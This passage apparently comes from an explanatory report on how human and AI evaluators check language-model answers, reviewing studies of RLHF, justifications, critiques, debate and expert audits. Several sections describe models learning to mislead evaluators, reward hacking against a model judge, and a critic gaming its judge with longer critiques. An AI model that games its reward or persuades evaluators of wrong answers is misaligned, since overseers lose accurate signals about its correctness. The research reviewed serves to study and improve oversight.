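Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since criticized the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through its code and found that the model had trained on heavily shortened passages. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they found that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages were rated as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound convincing.

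Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two passage set-ups, the one with general chat preferences. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern reported by Wen and colleagues disappeared.

But when they put the shortened passages back and kept their other changes, the pattern still didn't return, although accuracy stayed close to chance. In their summary, they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text. This comparison doesn't support going that far, since the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference. They did less work on the programs, where shortening affected only about a third of the problem descriptions. A cap on length may also have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

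Wen and colleagues answered that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but Chandna and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't mention it.

The dispute is mostly about whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. It has less bearing on the findings about the evaluators, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and nobody else appears to have done so. After RLHF, the evaluators approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers about passages. The criticism makes this more worrying, because the evaluators had the whole passage on screen and were still persuaded by a model that had learned from little more than the openings of passages.

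### What an evaluator needs in order to catch an error

Ability covers several different things, and an evaluator can have most of them and still fail for want of one.

An evaluator may lack the knowledge to spot an error. If a Portuguese translation of a lease leaves out the word "not", an evaluator who reads no Portuguese won't notice, however long she looks at it.

An evaluator may have the knowledge to check an answer but no access to the evidence. A lawyer checking a summary of a court case may know which paragraph of the judgment to read, but have no subscription to the database that holds it. Wen and colleagues' readers had the evidence but not the time to read it, which has much the same effect.

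Evaluators' ability also depends on their tools. The programmers could run the code. Otherwise, they would have had to follow the loops by hand, which few people can do reliably for a long program in ten minutes.

Finally, the evaluator has to know what to test. The programmers could read Python, had the full problem description and could run whatever they liked, but it apparently didn't occur to them to try a very large number or an empty list. An evaluator who tests the grading program only on whole marks has the same problem. Testing ten more whole marks will make her more confident without bringing her closer to finding the fault at 62.5.

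In the checking rule, lacking any of these reduces *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, so even a large bonus may not help. The lawyer needs a subscription, the programmers need a list of awkward inputs, and the translation needs a different evaluator. An employer who sees only a high false positive rate can't tell which remedy is needed. It could find out by asking evaluators to record what they checked, as Wen and colleagues did when they kept the programmers' tests.

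Not knowing what to test is probably the hardest gap in ability for evaluators to notice in themselves. An evaluator who can't read Portuguese knows it, but a programmer whose tests all pass has no sign that she left out the one that would have exposed a bug.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

AI answers often come with a justification, such as worked steps or a list of reasons, which might partly make up for an evaluator's lack of ability. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure whether it does. They call a justification verifiable if it helps a judge tell whether the answer is right.

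The judge first sees only the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is right. The same judge, or a comparable one, then sees the justification as well and gives a verdict. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was correct. They work out the share of correct second verdicts in each group, and take the plain average:

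*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

The letters describe the judge's first verdict. FP means she approved a wrong answer, TN that she rejected a wrong answer, FN that she rejected a right answer, and TP that she approved a right answer.

Averaging scores by group keeps larger groups from outweighing errors in smaller ones. A judge who approves everything scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right answers. The average is 0.5, the same as guessing, no matter how often the model is right.

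Most of the judges in the study were AI models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). To see whether the models could stand in for people, the researchers also tested 19 students who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without, all to competition mathematics problems. They had about three minutes for each, earned more if they were accurate, and couldn't use a calculator, scratch paper or a search engine.

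The students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. The justifications didn't help much, apparently because the students could work out most of the problems in their heads.

Without reasoning first, the AI judges were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw a justification. Zhu and colleagues conclude that justifications help most when they provide information the judge would otherwise lack. That makes sense, but this comparison exaggerates the gain. The researchers deliberately filled half of the test with answers that quick AI verdicts got wrong, so a score near 50% from the answer alone was almost guaranteed. When the judges could reason first, they reached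 85.0% without any justification.

Agreement between the students and the AI judges was about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) in the settings the researchers chose for the rest of the study. They call this high, though many statisticians would call it moderate. The remaining results come only from AI judges, so they are best read as hypotheses about people.

Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of rewriting justifications without changing the answers. Tidying the style did little good. On school arithmetic problems, shorter and simpler versions lowered the score for all three models tested, by 0.058 to 0.080, mostly because judges missed more wrong answers. Cutting repetition may also have removed places where an error was visible. The judges were AI models, which don't get tired, so this result doesn't show whether shorter text would help a tired evaluator. Making the less certain answers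 sound less certain changed the score by less than 0.02 in most cases, because the models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were wrong.

Two methods worked better, and both brought in outside information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same problem, then rewrote the justification to point out where the answers differed. This raised the score for every model on both mathematics tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. The table breaks down the largest gain, for the model OLMo2-7B on school arithmetic.

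| Answers | Correct verdicts, original justification | Correct verdicts, rewritten justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and approved at first | 52% | 69% |
| Wrong, and rejected at first | 77% | 80% |
| Right, and rejected at first | 76% | 85% |
| Right, and approved at first | 89% | 94% |
| Average | 74% | 82% |

The judges improved most on the wrong answers they would otherwise have approved, which matter most for the false positive rate.

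The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions. If several answers repeat the same false date, comparing them won't expose the error. For these questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim. The model that rewrote the justification then added a note next to any claim that Claude had judged wrong or couldn't confirm. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

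A note that says a claim is wrong is a lot like the blue line in the maze study, since the reader only has to trust the fact-checker instead of finding the error herself. That may be risky, because people who saw an AI assistant's judgements in the study by Jain and colleagues tended to accept its mistakes too. Notes that link to a source might be safer, since they would reduce the effort of checking and leave the verdict to the evaluator.

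More accurate models didn't generally give more verifiable justifications. Among seven models, the most accurate often had the lowest verifiability scores. But strong models make few errors, and those tend to be on hard questions, where any judge would struggle. DeepSeek-V3 solved 98.5% of the competition problems, so it gave only about three wrong answers in 200. Llama 4 Maverick, another strong model, solved 90% of those problems and had the highest verifiability score on them.

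### Would experts do better?

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy for missing knowledge, but researchers often do without them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues, which found that only 28% of studies with human evaluation of computer-written text used experts in the subject. The 2026 study asked researchers to assess AI answers about their own papers, which is close to ideal because few people know a paper better than the person who wrote it.

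A 2023 study by David Rein and colleagues shows how much knowledge can matter. Specialists wrote 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the subject answered 34% correctly, though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The outsiders presumably tried hard, but without the background they could make little use of what they found.

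These people were answering questions, and recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing the right one. An outsider might also do better when an answer comes with sources, because she can at least confirm that they exist. But she would probably find it hard to reject a confident answer to one of these questions.

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then said how far they agreed with an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 29% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. Rating a lesson leaves more room for judgement than checking a drug dose, so an expert may accept a score that differs from hers as a fair opinion.

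Neither of these 2026 studies compares experts with lay evaluators on the same answers, nor do Wen and colleagues, who list this as a question for further research. A good comparison would use several kinds of error, because expertise probably doesn't help equally with all of them. A cardiologist should catch an impossible dose that a layperson would approve. But if an answer cites a plausible trial that doesn't exist, she may do no better than a layperson who looks it up, and she could do worse if the claim fits what she already believes and she sees no reason to check.

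## What unchecked ratings do to models trained on them

When thousands of evaluators approve wrong answers for the same reason, training can teach a model to give them more of what they liked. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Evaluators approve some answers without adequate verification.
2. Their verdicts on those answers follow cues, such as a confident tone or a long list of references.
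3. Training makes a model produce more of whatever earns approval.
4. On hard tasks, a model can improve its cues more easily than its correctness.

If all four hold, training on hard tasks favours looking right over being right. The model needs no intention to deceive anyone.

An evaluator who always rewards a confident tone pushes the model towards that tone, while one who clicks at random adds noise that slows learning. The first evaluator may look like the better worker because her verdicts are consistent.

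### A toy case

Suppose that 30% of verdicts follow correctness and 70% follow a cue, such as a list of references. The first group of verdicts approves exactly the right answers, and the second approves exactly the answers that have the cue. Then

approval rate = 0.3 × (share of answers that are right) + 0.7 × (share that have the cue)

If the share of right answers rises by 5 points, approval rises by 1.5 points. If the share with the cue rises by 5 points, approval rises by 3.5. The table shows how these gains change with the share of verdicts that follow correctness. (All the numbers are invented.)

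| Verdicts that follow correctness | Gain from 5 points of correctness | Gain from 5 points of the cue | Gain from 5 points of correctness that bring 4 points of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

If correctness and the cue are equally easy to improve, improving correctness raises approval more when over half of the verdicts are based on correctness rather than the cue. If the same amount of training can add either 5 points of correctness or 15 points of the cue, that share has to exceed 75%.

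The last column is for a cue that tracks the truth. A model that gets better at finding real sources will also have more references to show, so evaluators who only look for references reward it too. Correctness then raises approval more than the cue does, even when only 30% of verdicts depend on correctness. But this holds only while the cue is hard to fake. If the same training could add 15 points of invented references, approval would rise by 10.5 points, far more than 4.3.

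Approval can also rise while correctness falls. Suppose 60% of answers are right and 60% have the cue, so approval is 60%. If training then raises the cue to 80% and lowers correctness to 55%, approval rises to 72.5%. If wrong answers have the cue as often as right ones, the false positive rate rises from 42% to 56%. Wen and colleagues also measured a rise in this rate. The share of answers that evaluators check, 30% here, may also shrink, because on Chaiken's account a more polished answer makes an evaluator feel sure sooner.

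### Does approval pull away from correctness?

Good evidence supports the third premise, though it comes from a model judge instead of human evaluators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers also had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

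The reward kept rising throughout training, but the model's accuracy rose only at first, from slightly below the judge's own 67% to a peak of 72.6%, and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less related to whether answers were right. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how it is given. The early rise shows that training on flawed verdicts can improve a model before it starts to do harm. Without the correct answers, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

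Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task and the model. When Chandna and colleagues repeated part of Wen and colleagues' training with the full passages and a newer model, accuracy improved and the misleading pattern disappeared. If a model can learn to answer correctly, doing so may be the easiest way to earn approval. The premise is most plausible for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which are often also the hardest for evaluators to check.

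### Where programs do the checking

In much of mathematics and programming, a developer can avoid the problem by having software, rather than evaluators, check the answers. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their model for matching the known answer, its accuracy peaked at 77.3%, almost five percentage points higher than with the model judge.

Automatic tests also have gaps. A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. A weak test can also act like a cue. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on programs, it earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests. Developers can fix this by adding tests, but no list of tests can determine whether a medical summary leaves out the warning that matters to a particular patient.

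For answers like that, human verdicts still play a part, but outsiders can't easily tell how large a part. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training in areas without automatic tests relies substantially on expert labels, ratings by language models or both. They cite 2025 technical reports by two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Qwen, which are limited evidence of what other companies do now. The 2026 reports about OpenAI's contractors suggest that human rating continues on a large scale, but don't show how much weight it has in training. People can also influence training indirectly, by writing the criteria that a model judge applies.

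### A critique is another message to check

Developers who still need evaluators can try to make checking easier, for example by having an AI point out what may be wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Evaluators who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

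The evaluators saved no time, however, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The critiques may have been good enough to use unedited, or the evaluators may have trusted them without much thought. A count of flaws can't show which, because it also rises when a critic finds fault with things that don't matter. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to computer code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues, the two studies show that critiques help people find flaws, but that critics can also invent problems.

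An evaluator can verify a critique, scrutinise it or accept it because it sounds expert, as she can with any other message. How much the critique helps depends on what she can check in it. Nadia, who can't read Python, can check the claim "this program returns 62 for a mark of 62.5" by typing in the mark and looking at the result. If the critique said only that the rounding was unsound, she would have to accept it on trust.

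Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An evaluator who believes every objection rejects 24 wrong answers and 14 right ones, and so judges 80 of the 100 correctly. If she checks each objection and always reaches the truth, she makes 38 checks instead of 100 and judges 94 correctly. But the six wrong answers that drew no objection get through, however careful she is with the rest. (These numbers are invented too.)

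Elasky and colleagues tested when a critique helps a judge, using only AI models. In five pairings, a stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with when the judge was given only the solver's defence. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than later rebuttals.

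In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Without a critic, one of those judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31% and tended to summarise the critic's view instead. Those critics were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and five pairings aren't enough to tell whether this or the drop in checking mattered more. The result still fits the concern about people, because help with checking can replace an evaluator's own checking.

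Evidence on human judges is thinner. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examined people judging answers from a model that was usually right. In the second of its two studies, participants could research the answers online, and one group also got research guidance from the same model. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using one AI-written critique and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove that people anchored on the critique, but the narrow range is what we would expect if they had. An employer who measured rating quality by agreement would count the narrower range as an improvement.

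### Debate before human judges

An evaluator who hears an objection from only one AI has nobody to point out its flaws. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge could reach the right verdict without being able to solve the problem.

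*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

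Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage is less clear than it looks, because only 92 judges read debates, of whom 38 were correct before and 53 after. Their starting accuracy was also below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only shook their beliefs and left them guessing would have produced more than half of the gain. Taken alone, 53 correct out of 92 isn't reliably better than chance.

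The evidence is stronger when we include the people who read a debate before discussing it in groups. In the combined sample, 61.3% were right after reading, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those (58.4%) wasn't reliably above chance.

Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% afterwards. When the researchers combined judges' separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. An employer with three evaluators per answer may therefore do better to combine their separate verdicts than to have them discuss the answer, although about a third of the group verdicts were still wrong.

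An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. After debates on factual claims about the disease, they judged the claims correctly 70.1% of the time. Both studies tested scrutiny more than verification, because the judges weighed arguments that a model had written to persuade them. A judge who could open the disputed source might do better, and she could use the debate to decide which source to open.

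Kenton and colleagues trained one debater model both to write solutions and to criticise them. They rewarded each role with its share of the judge's eight votes, so a solution that won six votes earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on known answers. It also held up much better as training went on.

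But in early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good objections. As in the toy case, if a critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, training will improve whatever convinces the judge, even though the critic is there to help. The experiment covered only mathematics and had no human evaluators, who may have a weakness other than a preference for length.

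### What an expert audit can catch

Because ordinary evaluators miss errors, a developer could ask experts to check a random sample of answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such audits in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 checked answers, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 points. A plain random sample of the same size would be off by about 2.8, so the grouping helped only a little.

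An audit of that size would easily expose the problem in the toy case, where approval reaches 72.5% while only 55% of answers are right. The developer could then stop training or change how evaluators work. But if evaluators have judged 100,000 answers and experts check 200 of them, the audit estimates the size of the problem without showing which of the other 99,800 verdicts are wrong. Random audits may therefore be enough to detect the problem, and knowing about them may motivate evaluators, but they don't supply the correct verdicts that training needs.

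An audit also assumes that the experts are right. Choi and colleagues work out what happens if they aren't. Let *θ* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the experts approve, and *α* their false positive rate. The share they approve is then

*r* = *s* × *θ* + *α* × (1 − *θ*)

Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the experts approve 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They approve 57% + 16% = 73% of all answers, and a larger sample won't bring that figure closer to 60%. If the developer knows the approval rates for right and wrong answers, it can recover the true share of right answers as (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 60%.

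Training can make this correction inaccurate. If wrong answers become more convincing and the experts now approve 60% of them, the experts will approve 81% of all answers. A developer that still uses the experts' old error rates will calculate an accuracy of about 75% and believe the model has improved by 15 points, when it hasn't improved. The developer has to measure the experts' errors again on the new model's answers, using cases somebody has settled with much more time or better evidence.

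### When a model helps with the audit

Expert time is expensive, so a developer might have a second model judge thousands of answers and use experts only to measure that model's error rates. The same formula applies, with the model judge's rates in place of the experts'. If the model judge approves 78% of answers overall, including 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%.

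The experts still have to estimate the 90% and 30% rates, and dividing by the difference between them magnifies any error in the estimates. For a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the difference is only 0.2, so dividing by it multiplies errors by five. Like a careless evaluator, such a judge can look accurate when most answers are right.

Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven's answers to text questions, which made 56 pairs. The model judge would reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only six pairs. The largest reduction would be about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but using it would take four times as many human labels as auditing the answers directly. On questions with images, no pair saved any labels.

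The model judge also costs money to run. For each of the six successful pairs, the researchers calculated how much a human label must cost before the judge becomes cheaper. The thresholds were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $15 an hour, the lowest threshold is equivalent to 22 seconds of human work, so that pair would save money on almost any real check. The pair with the highest threshold would save money only on checks that take a person more than 86 minutes.

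These break-even costs are optimistic in one respect, because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge on. They also apply only to multiple-choice questions at October 2026 prices. Cheaper models would lower them, but wouldn't help the 50 pairs that need at least as many human labels as a direct audit. The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but Kenton and colleagues saw a judge's verdicts get worse as another model trained against it.

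### Do model judges escape the problem?

Cue-following doesn't seem to come only from people being tired or badly paid. A study of how models weigh evidence suggests that replacing people with model judges wouldn't end it, even though models don't get bored and a developer can afford to have them check every answer.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a plausible method, but in some versions the analyst's statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst reported a range of 74.97% to 75.03% from a survey of 2,400 accounts, when a sample of that size gives a range of about 73.3% to 76.7%.

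When the researchers showed a model only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, it identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, the same models mostly didn't challenge it. Averaged over three subjects, the analyst's estimate gained about 74% as much influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible range in 15% of its written reasoning, and still relied on the analyst in 65% of those cases. Jargon that didn't fit the question gained the analyst little influence, so the models were responding to a suitable analytical style without checking whether the numbers were possible.

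The study tested how models combine sources, so applying it to model judges is an inference. A judge asked to find mistakes in one answer is closer to the review condition, where the models did well on the impossible range. However, they also criticised every valid claim there, and a developer can't use a judge that finds fault with everything to decide which answers to reward. No model caught a subtler flaw, a *p*-value too small for the design of the experiment, more than 23% of the time.

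Telling the models to think critically about all the sources made little difference, but a checklist that named the exact statistical checks did more. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the checklist cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid.

Pradhan and Goley describe this as blanket scepticism. That seems too harsh, since one model's gap between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and the gap also widened for the other five models. But a developer has to know what kind of error to expect before writing such a checklist, much as Wen and colleagues' programmers needed to know which inputs to try. Newer models may also do better without one.

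Further training may not fix this by itself. The researchers followed the open model OLMo 3 through four stages of training, the last two of which rewarded answers that a program could verify. Over those stages, the difference in influence between a suitable method and misplaced jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. A developer who used a judge like this to train another model would probably reward a well-described method more than correct numbers.
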